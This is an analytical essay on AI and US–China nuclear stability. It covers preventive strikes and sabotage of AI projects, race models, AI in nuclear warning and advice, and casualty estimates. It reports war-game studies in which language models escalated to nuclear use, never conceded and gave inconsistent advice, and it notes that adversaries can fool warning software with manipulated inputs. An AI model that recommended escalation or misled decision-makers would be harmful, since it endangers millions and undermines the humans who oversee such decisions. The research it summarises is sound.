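chance that AI will cancel the deterrent × chance that the attack prevents this × loss from being dominated > added chance of nuclear war × loss from nuclear war

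Suppose a leader sees a 20% chance that the rival will come to dominate their country, and a 50% chance that an attack would prevent this. A leader who thought domination as bad as nuclear war would attack only if doing so added less than 10 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. If the attack would probably only delay the rival, with a 10% chance of preventing domination permanently, the limit would fall to 2 points.

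AI probably could not neutralize China's deterrent without years of building new hardware, but the danger of a preventive attack depends on what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms. They consider attacks meant to secure the advantages of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds human abilities, and attacks meant to deny those advantages to a rival. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from their work that telling policymakers how powerful AI might become could itself make war more likely. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response.

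Some Americans already discuss attacking first. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) said in 2026 that US agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. *Look who wants to start another war!*, by the blogger ludditus, quotes the South China Morning Post's report of his remarks. But CNAS (2026) also argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into useful, affordable capabilities and might fail.

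The case for a preventive strike is weaker if a country can lose the AI race and still survive. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if nuclear deterrence survives, the losing country may lose distant conventional wars but can still protect its own territory. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* likewise does not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat to the United States.

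A frightened state also has alternatives to attacking. Goldstein and Salib suggest that, besides delegating or automating its launch decisions, it might threaten to set off a hidden nuclear stockpile large enough to wreck the climate.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that states could turn this temptation to attack into a kind of deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, so none would make such a bid.

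Their ladder of measures starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage of a project, open cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and then physical attacks on the data centres. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. They present physical attacks as a last resort.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two arrangements work differently.

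| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to giving its owner dominance |
| When the threatened state acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it needs | Nuclear weapons that survive | A way to reach the rival's computers, staff or suppliers |
| How long it should last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify each other's restraint |

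Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept these differences and compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say sabotage does not require a state to survive an attack and retaliate, or even to admit responsibility.

But the difference in timing removes much of what makes nuclear deterrence stable. A country with secure submarines can wait out a false alarm, while one that relies on sabotage could miss its chance by waiting for better evidence. It has to act before its rival finishes, and preferably before the rival protects its data centres.

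### Objections and replies

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equivalent of an incoming missile. Capabilities grow in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a fleet of AIs designing its successors with no human involvement would be a clear enough line. They add that deterrence can work even when the line is somewhat vague. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke American nuclear retaliation, yet no one has taken down the US power grid.

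The proposed line already looks blurred in late 2026. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, and outsiders would struggle to identify the day human involvement stopped mattering. The power grid is also a poor comparison, because a change in how a company does research isn't obvious in the way a blackout is.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that AI could go from automating research to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this transition at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines with a wider margin.

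A rival's AI progress is only partly visible. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja also think security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to spy on them. But satellites cannot detect better algorithms. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that sabotage would only slow progress, because software and chips would keep improving until developers no longer needed giant data centres.

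Dispersed computing would have a similar effect. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state could train a model across many sites, move the work after an attack, or build underground. In a comment under their article, a defender of the proposal replies that states should agree to keep their computing concentrated and exposed. That is a lot to ask of governments, because the security that keeps out foreign saboteurs also keeps criminals from stealing a powerful model. The commenter's more practical suggestion is to treat stealing a model as a mild form of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between rivals without destroying anything.

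Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter at all. A state that stops its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid that loss. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is still useful against such a state, because protecting its data centres would use up money and time. That is a reasonable case for using sabotage to slow a rival, but in making it they give up much of the claim that the threat would prevent the race.

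The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate into war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could repair software flaws so quickly that hacking would no longer work, leaving missiles as the only credible threat.

A preventive attack on American data centres would be extremely dangerous for China. Its bombers lack intercontinental range, so the obvious way to quickly destroy a data centre deep inside the United States is with an intercontinental missile, and the United States could not tell from its satellites whether the warhead was conventional. American aircraft attacking a data centre deep inside China would probably have to disable radars and command posts on the way, which China might see as the start of an attempt to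 disarm it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts their proposal, and that an agreed ladder would at least make each side's moves easier to interpret. They are right that governments will consider sabotage anyway. But a published ladder could also make the lower steps seem safer than they are, because a government that found foreign code in its data centres would not know whether the intruder had also entered its nuclear command system.

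Other RAND researchers want to reduce the temptation to attack preventively. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on withstanding whatever a rival's AI enables it to do.

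### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring decisive military power should oppose a race to build it. A rival that believed the same would try to steal the technology. The leader would lose its lead if the theft succeeded and might be attacked if it failed. The winner would also risk losing control of the AI, or giving a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

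Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They attribute this model to supporters of racing. They then lower the payoffs for racing to reflect its dangers and the doubt that winning would bring dominance, and conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so.

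The table gives illustrative payoffs to one state in each version. The last column, calculated from these payoffs, shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before restraint is at least as good as racing.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No level is enough |
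| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, corrected | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

The gap between 11% and 100% comes mainly from the different values given to what a state would gain by winning alone. If Katzke and Futerman had valued that gain at 9 instead of 2, the confidence needed would be 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their exact numbers, but with the corrected numbers, even slight doubt about the rival favours racing. Their case for restraint therefore relies on their further argument that a state can change its rival's behaviour through deterrence, cooperation and its own example.

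*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is much gloomier. Its formal model uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI first, with no attack involved. If the AI escapes control, both states suffer the same catastrophe, whichever of them deployed it. The size of the catastrophe therefore drops out of the choice between leading and following. With nothing for second place, a state deploys once the prize exceeds:

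cost of deployment ÷ chance that the AI is safe

Suppose deploying an AI lowers a state's payoff by 1, a catastrophe would lower it by 100, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. The state would deploy for any prize above 1.25, although the prize would have to exceed 26.25 to justify the risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe lowered the payoff by 1,000, the prize needed to justify the risk would rise to about 251, but the state would still deploy for anything above 1.25. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, more destructive retaliation makes a first strike less attractive, because a state that waits can avoid the catastrophe.

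Each state has more reason to deploy first if it believes it is more careful than its rival. If each state in this example thought its own AI had an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, each would try to deploy first to keep the other from doing so, even if winning brought no other benefit.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result with an earlier RAND model, in which mutual restraint could be stable if the harm from losing control exceeded the advantage of being first. Their model covers the choice before a race begins, while the gloomier one assumes that the rival is already racing. Neither model settles whether states would sabotage each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that they would in a single-round game, but that adding growing shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

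### What a lead of months changes

The argument for preventive attack and the most pessimistic race model both depend on the assumption that first place brings near-total victory. That assumption does not hold in late 2026, because the American lead is about seven months by Pimpale's estimate, far shorter than the time needed to build weapons that could disarm China. In the pessimistic model, the pressure to deploy first disappears if second place is worth half the total prize.

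A short lead could still become a large one. If AI made research ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the old speed. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on this possibility. But China might steal the software in the meantime.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a close race is one of the few situations in which a rival might not attack, because it still hopes to win. The short US lead therefore makes a Chinese attack less likely, but it also gives both countries a reason to cut corners on safety. Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments understand the stakes, which is harder to check because leaders may privately believe much more or less about superintelligence than they say.

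Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claimed in 2025 that no race between states had begun. Companies are racing now, but Chinese developers still let anyone download many of their best models, which would be odd if China were seeking sole control of the technology.

### Why the United States did not attack in 1964

The United States has considered a preventive attack on China before. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Between 1960 and 1964, American officials discussed how to stop China from building its first nuclear weapon, and military planners listed options ranging from sabotage and a blockade to air strikes. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against the programme or accept American action,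 but Khrushchev was not interested.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. He also doubted that the United States knew where all the important facilities were, and thought China could rebuild what it lost. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. The bomb China tested a month later used enriched uranium. American analysts had expected plutonium, so they had misunderstood an important part of the programme.

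The same doubts apply to AI with more force. Software is harder to locate than a uranium plant, and data centres are quicker to replace. China also had no nuclear weapons in 1964, so it could not have retaliated against an American city, whereas either country would now be attacking a nuclear power. The main difference in favour of an attack is that the stakes are higher. Johnson could argue that the United States would remain far stronger than a China with a few bombs, but a leader who expected a rival's superintelligence to neutralise their country's nuclear deterrent could not make the same argument.

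In 1964, the advisers wanted to look closely at attacking China's nuclear facilities only if the United States was already fighting China for other reasons. A war over Taiwan would create the same opening for attacks on AI projects, because leaders in Washington and Beijing would no longer have to decide whether stopping a project was worth starting a war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the fighting could also cut off American supplies even if nobody intended it. Data centres have already become wartime targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

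## Deciding what AI may do in nuclear decisions

A government that doubts it could retaliate has a reason to put AI into its nuclear command system. Software might detect an attack sooner, or fire back after the leaders were dead. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the less a state trusts its second strike, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. By that reasoning, China is under more pressure than the United States to take that risk.

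AI could read warning sensors, summarise intelligence, advise on options or carry out a launch. Launch is the easiest to rule out, and both governments have said that humans will control it. Deciding whether to allow AI in warning and advice is harder, because it could be useful there but could also mislead a president who makes the final decision.

Stated American policy covers more than the final decision. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop at every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". But the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* points out that such commitments include little detail on how to carry them out. In the past, keeping a human in the loop has meant that people check what the command system reports, deal with technical faults and decide whether to launch. Outsiders know even less about Chinese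 practice, which they must infer from general statements and research papers.

### Reading the warning sensors

According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the American early-warning system already uses semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Chinese military researchers favour machine learning for combining sensor data. Both countries keep secret how far they have gone beyond older, rule-based software.

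Faster software could give leaders a little more time to decide. On the rough timings used earlier, Chinese leaders would have three to 19 minutes, and even instant detection and transmission would add only four minutes.

AI might also reduce false alarms, since software can compare far more data than a tired officer can, but that is hard to prove. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so Horowitz expects engineers to train the software on simulated ones, which may differ from a real attack in ways the engineers have not thought of.

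Suppose a program never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. How much to trust an alarm would still depend on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded.

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One in a million (ordinary day) | 1% |
| One in 10,000 (tense period) | 50% |
| One in 1,000 (severe crisis) | 91% |

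An officer therefore has to interpret the alarm in light of the political situation, and a mistaken belief that war is close would make a false alarm much more convincing. Nobody could confirm the program's error rate from experience either, because it would take about 30,000 days (82 years) without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur on no more than one day in 10,000.

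An enemy could also try to deceive the software. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that developers have long struggled to make AI resist manipulated inputs. An attacker could use this weakness to hide a launch, and a third party could use it to fake one.

Having an officer review an AI system's output helps only if the officer is willing to disagree with it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement or other evidence, can make officers less willing to do so. In experiments that Horowitz describes, people monitoring a system did worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed advice that contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be fully reliable. In 2003, American forces fired on friendly aircraft partly because they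 wrongly trusted the Patriot missile system's identification of them.

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov resisted this bias in 1983, when he reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a malfunction. His successors might find it harder to overrule software that had been right for 20 years. Training can help, but Horowitz's earlier research with Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence in it.

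### Summarising intelligence

AI could save the most work here. A language model could condense thousands of reports into a page on whether China was preparing to fire.

The Soviet Union tried something similar with much cruder technology. Its VRYAN program was meant to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that the resulting bias contributed to the 1983 war scare, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

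A summary can mislead even when the software works as designed. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that states understand deterrence differently and that AI systems built on one state's assumptions may misread another's signals. Zatsepina studies Russia, but the problem also applies to China. If Chinese missile trucks left their bases to survive an attack, a model trained mainly on American strategic writing might describe the move as preparation to launch one.

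An omission from an AI-written summary may be harder to catch than a false alarm. Officers can check a reported missile launch against a second sensor, but a president reading a one-page summary has no way to notice what the software left out. An analyst could find the missing report by reading the originals, though a crisis may not leave enough time.

### Advising on options

Language models are entering American defence work, though nothing public suggests that either government would consult one during a nuclear crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that algorithms might give commanders under pressure lists of options that could leave out more creative solutions.

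*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave when they play the leaders themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one.

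At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and the level of strategic nuclear threats in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because a model chose it and twice because of simulated accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The 95% figure may overstate actual use. Payne's scale ranks threatening a strategic attack above using a tactical weapon, so a game in which a model only made the threat would still count as having passed the level for tactical use.

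GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of other details of the scenarios. Even so, testing the model only in open-ended games would have made it seem far more restrained than it was under deadlines, and a real nuclear crisis is likely to have deadlines.

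*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single multiple-choice questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or they could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

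The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of these answers, but recommended threatening to use them much more often. The combined rate for nuclear threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's nationality does not explain this difference. The rate also depended on which country the model was advising, from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in the countries' policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most eight percentage points.

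Inconsistency is a more basic problem with using the models as advisers. When asked the same escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions. The rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who favoured a nuclear threat could therefore keep asking until a model recommended one. If a model recommended a nuclear option 20% of the time, asking five times would give a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵).

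However, consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

### Comparing models with people

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies but looks far more dangerous in Payne's, partly because a game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and even a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to a 28% chance over a game. But GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 64% of its games, so repetition alone probably does not explain the gap. An opponent that kept escalating and a game that always ended with a winner probably contributed.

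People also use nuclear weapons fairly often in war games, as the table shows. The last row comes from Schwartz and Horowitz's summary of the hacking game described earlier.

| Exercise | Players | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 models, 21 games | Up to 95% of games; all-out war in 3 |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, single questions | Under 2% of escalation answers |
| CSIS and MIT | 85 people, 15 games | About half of games; cities attacked in 3 |
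| Schneider and colleagues | 115 human teams | 11–21% of groups that could hack the enemy's command network, in one scenario |

We cannot tell from these figures whether models are more dangerous than people, because the scenarios and rules differed. The endings are more informative. Ten of the 15 CSIS games ended in a ceasefire, while no model in Payne's games made even a symbolic concession. But in some prompts, Payne told a leader that "this opportunity may not come again", which did little to encourage compromise.

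A closer comparison is a US–China war game in which models and national security experts faced the same crisis. Jensen and colleagues report its finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options. Their own benchmark has no human answers for comparison.

Simulated games are good for finding ways an AI adviser could fail, such as becoming much more aggressive near a deadline, but they cannot measure how often a real adviser would fail. A real adviser would have different instructions and access to secret documents, and it would probably be a newer model, since developers have already surpassed all three models Payne tested. The games also leave out the people who would read the advice. A reckless recommendation does little harm if a general rejects it, but automation bias makes rejection less certain.

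Models may be more useful for studying crises before they happen. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations of American nuclear strategy, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The simulated sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, well before their national survival was at stake, and nuclear use usually remained limited. Keay argues that AI could eventually examine millions of scenarios, compared with the handful that a human staff examines.

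Keay's results agree with the CSIS games, in which fear of defeat was the main cause of nuclear use. But Keay had given the model military doctrine and lessons from earlier war games, so the agreement is weak confirmation. If the simulations share a mistaken assumption about Chinese leaders, running a million of them won't correct it. The method is better at finding possibilities that planners have overlooked than at estimating how likely those possibilities are.

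### Letting software launch

An automated system already delivers the American launch order to crews once a person activates an emergency action message. The United States has been reluctant to automate more. In 2016 Robin Rand, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said the new B-21 bomber would have a crew, and cited its nuclear mission as a particular reason for wanting one.

An automated system could retaliate even if an attack had killed everyone with the authority to order it, as the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to ensure. It could also make threats more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. That risk would not deter a computer unless someone programmed it to take the risk into account.

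Schwartz and Horowitz tested this second idea with survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear attack if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system launches automatically if it detects NATO's intervention.

In a survey of 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed defying Putin's threat rose from 11% to 20%. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

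The 117 members of Parliament in the third sample put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions, but automation made them nine points less likely to support defying the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

The effect in a real crisis would probably be smaller. Respondents in the surveys were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that a real government would find it very hard to prove its system was on and would have every reason to bluff. The paper calls the effects "meaningful but modest".

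The benefit is also small compared with the danger. If an automated system had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of being triggered by a false alarm, the chance of an accidental launch during a 30-day crisis would be about 3%. With two such systems facing each other, it would be about 6%. For China, a threat to launch automatically in response to a conventional attack would openly contradict its no-first-use pledge.

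### Keeping AI out of warning and advice as well

Some of the same objections apply to using AI for warning and advice. Nobody can test the software on a real nuclear war, an enemy will try to fool it, and the people meant to check it may defer to it. A government that kept AI out of the whole process would avoid these problems and could state its rule simply.

But people make dangerous mistakes too, and computers have been part of nuclear warning since the 1960s. A complete ban would have to distinguish machine learning from the software that already processes sensor data, and it might rule out tools that could expose a false alarm. Horowitz warns that distrust of a new technology can persist after its faults are fixed, which could keep armed forces from using warning software that works. Horowitz also doubts that armed forces would fully automate warning, because they want reliable systems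 and dislike giving up control.

In early warning, the case for AI is strongest when it is used to look for signs that an apparent attack is a false alarm. Suppose a program dismissed 90% of false alarms but also 1% of real attacks. The United States could accept that error rate, because its submarines at sea could still retaliate. China would risk losing most of its silo missiles, so its commanders might prefer software that erred towards reporting an attack. If more of China's nuclear forces could survive a first strike, Beijing could more easily accept software that erred towards dismissing alarms.

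AI advice is harder to justify during a crisis than in peacetime planning. With three minutes to decide, a president could not examine a model's reasoning or check whether it would give the same answer twice. In peacetime, planners can spend months questioning its suggestions and comparing them with those of human experts. They would still have to check war plans for its errors, because a president in a hurry would probably choose from the options already prepared.

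## Estimating the deaths and the likelihood

A nuclear war between the United States and China could kill anywhere from a few thousand sailors to more than a hundred million people. The toll depends mainly on how many warheads explode over cities and how much radioactive dust the wind carries to them.

There is no agreed threshold for calling a nuclear war a catastrophe. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of forecasts, sets it at more than 10 million deaths worldwide within five years. A war would be catastrophic for both countries only if each suffered losses on roughly that scale. Ten million deaths would be about 3% of the US population but only 0.7% of China's. Either country could also lose its government, ports and power grid with far fewer deaths.

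### A few weapons at sea or on bases

A warhead that exploded over a group of warships far from land would kill thousands of sailors and few civilians. A strike on a base would kill more civilians because people live nearby.

Von Hippel, Lisowski and colleagues (2023), in *Humanitarian Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use in Northeast Asia*, simulated five possible wars and estimated the deaths from heat, blast, fire and radiation. In one, called "Not Going Well in Taiwan", China uses nuclear weapons first and the United States responds, for a total of 24 explosions of 8 to 300 kilotons each. The smallest war would kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The larger ones would kill millions and cause hundreds of thousands of later cancer deaths.

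The number of explosions is a poor guide to the harm. In the modelled scenarios, a single 10-kiloton terrorist bomb at ground level in a city caused cancer deaths on the same scale as the wars with 18 and 24 explosions, because a ground-level explosion throws up so much radioactive dust.

A war that stopped at this stage would be a disaster for the places hit but would probably leave both countries functioning. Von Hippel and colleagues ended all five of their war scenarios before an all-out exchange, but they note that the larger wars could easily have escalated into one.

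### An attack on nuclear forces

Most of the people killed by an American attack on China's silos would be far from any silo. An attacker may explode the warhead on the ground to be sure of destroying a hardened silo. The fireball then mixes with soil, and the wind carries the radioactive dust hundreds of kilometres before it settles as fallout.

*Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning* (Kristensen, Norris and McKinzie, 2006) simulated such an attack for the Federation of American Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council. China then had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. The study assumed that they were in silos in Henan, a crowded central province, and that one 455-kiloton warhead exploded on each silo. In the simulation, fallout caused more than 98% of the casualties and was hazardous more than 1,000 kilometres away.

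The attack would kill or injure 18 million people if everyone stayed outdoors for two days, but 4.7 million if everyone stayed indoors. Averaging the two cases, the study estimated 3.5 million dead and 7.7 million injured. (It also says that two-thirds of the casualties outdoors would die, but the average comes to 3.5 million deaths only if the share is one-third.) The estimated death toll fell to 460,000 with 20 warheads of 100 kilotons and rose to 11 million with 60 of the larger warheads.

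China's new silos are in less populated areas, but there are many more of them. In *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, Philippe and Stepanov (2023) simulated two 300-kiloton warheads striking each of 270 new silos, using the actual weather for every day of 2021.

| Deaths in China from fallout | Average day | Worst day |
|---|---|---|
| People shelter in ordinary buildings | 4.6 million | 13.9 million |
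| People have no shelter | 17.9 million | 46.6 million |

About 70% of the deaths came from the Yulin field, roughly 700 kilometres west of Beijing. When the wind blew towards the capital, about half of its 21 million inhabitants could die even if they had been warned to take shelter.

This attack had about 17 times the explosive power of the one in the 2006 study. Averaging the sheltered and unsheltered results, as that study did, gives about 11 million deaths, three times its estimate. China has since expanded the three fields to 320 silos. Scaling up the deaths at each field in proportion raises the sheltered average from 4.6 million to about 5.2 million.

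That figure could be too high or too low. Newer American fuzes, which let a warhead destroy a silo by exploding just above it, would roughly halve the fallout. But Philippe and Stepanov counted only deaths from acute radiation sickness, which leaves out deaths from blast, later cancers and contaminated food. A real first strike would also hit command posts, submarine ports, and older silos and missile bases in crowded provinces. It might bombard long stretches of road to destroy missile trucks.

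The American deaths would come from whatever warheads China could still fire. The 2006 study simulated several Chinese attacks on American cities, with the warheads exploding in the air to spread blast and heat as widely as possible.

| Warheads arriving | Explosive power of each | Killed | Killed or injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 megatons | 16–26 million | 41 million |
| 20 | 250 kilotons | 3–6 million | 12 million |
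| 75 | 20 of 4 megatons, 55 of 250 kilotons | Not stated | More than 50 million |
| 100 | 250 kilotons | Not stated | 20–30 million |

China's oldest intercontinental missiles carry the 4-megaton warheads. Its newer ones probably carry warheads of a few hundred kilotons, so the 250-kiloton rows are the better guide. On those figures, the four warheads that might arrive after a surprise attack would kill roughly 600,000 to 1.2 million Americans. The 90 that might arrive from a force on high alert would kill or injure 18 to 27 million. If between a quarter and a half of those people died, as in the second row, the death toll would be about 5 to 14 million.

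An American first strike could therefore be catastrophic for both countries, especially if China had already dispersed its missiles. Dispersal makes an attack less tempting, but a war would be deadlier if deterrence failed.

These totals leave out people who would die later because hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries had failed. They may also understate deaths from fire. Von Hippel and colleagues found that firestorms can kill more people than any other direct effect, and that military planners have historically given them too little weight.

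### A general exchange on cities

If China fired all its long-range missiles first, about 385 warheads might reach the United States. Scaling up the result for 100 warheads to 385 gives 77 to 115 million people killed or injured. That is probably too high, because the first warheads would hit the largest cities and later ones would hit places with fewer people. In the 2006 study, increasing the number of warheads from 20 to 75 added only about 10 million casualties.

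The possible harm to the United States has therefore grown much less than the number of Chinese warheads. The larger arsenal has mainly increased how many weapons China could lose and still devastate the United States.

The 2006 study did not simulate an American attack on Chinese cities, but a war between India and Pakistan that Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled in *Nature Food* in 2022 gives a rough guide. In one scenario, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each killed 164 million people directly. The United States has more than enough warheads for an attack of that size. Lawyers at US Strategic Command reportedly consider it illegal to target civilians deliberately, but many military headquarters, ports and arms factories are in cities.

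### Soot, cold and famine

A general exchange could also starve people in countries that took no part in the war. The heat of each explosion would start fires over a wide area, which could merge into a firestorm if there was enough to burn. Burning buildings, plastics and fuel produce soot, which rises with the hot air. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but if it rises above about 12 kilometres, there is little rain to remove it. Sunlight warms the dark particles and lifts them higher, and they spread around the world and stay up for years.

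Less sunlight would reach the ground, so temperatures and rainfall would fall and growing seasons would shorten. Harvests would shrink in many countries at once, and governments would probably stop exporting food. An attack on desert silos would produce little soot because there is little to burn, so this danger comes mainly from attacks on cities.

Xia and colleagues modeled how several amounts of soot would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. They assumed that international food trade stopped and that farmers did not switch to hardier crops. The first two rows below describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the third describes a war between the United States and Russia.

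| Soot | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

They did not model a war between the United States and China. A general exchange between the two would most resemble the middle row in number of weapons.

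Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, dispute how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate substantially. Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires from 100 weapons of 15 kilotons in a war between India and Pakistan. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, so the effect on the climate was far smaller than in earlier studies. When they instead put 5 million tonnes directly into the upper atmosphere, the simulated climate cooled about as much as in the earlier studies, so the disagreement is mostly about fire and smoke. Robock and other critics replied that the simulated neighbourhood contained too little fuel for a firestorm.

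The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, examined cases from a single explosion to large exchanges but left out fallout. It found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage between the explosion and its effects on society, and recommended that government agencies support systematic comparisons of the competing models. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies also wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the whole range of possible outcomes. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided.

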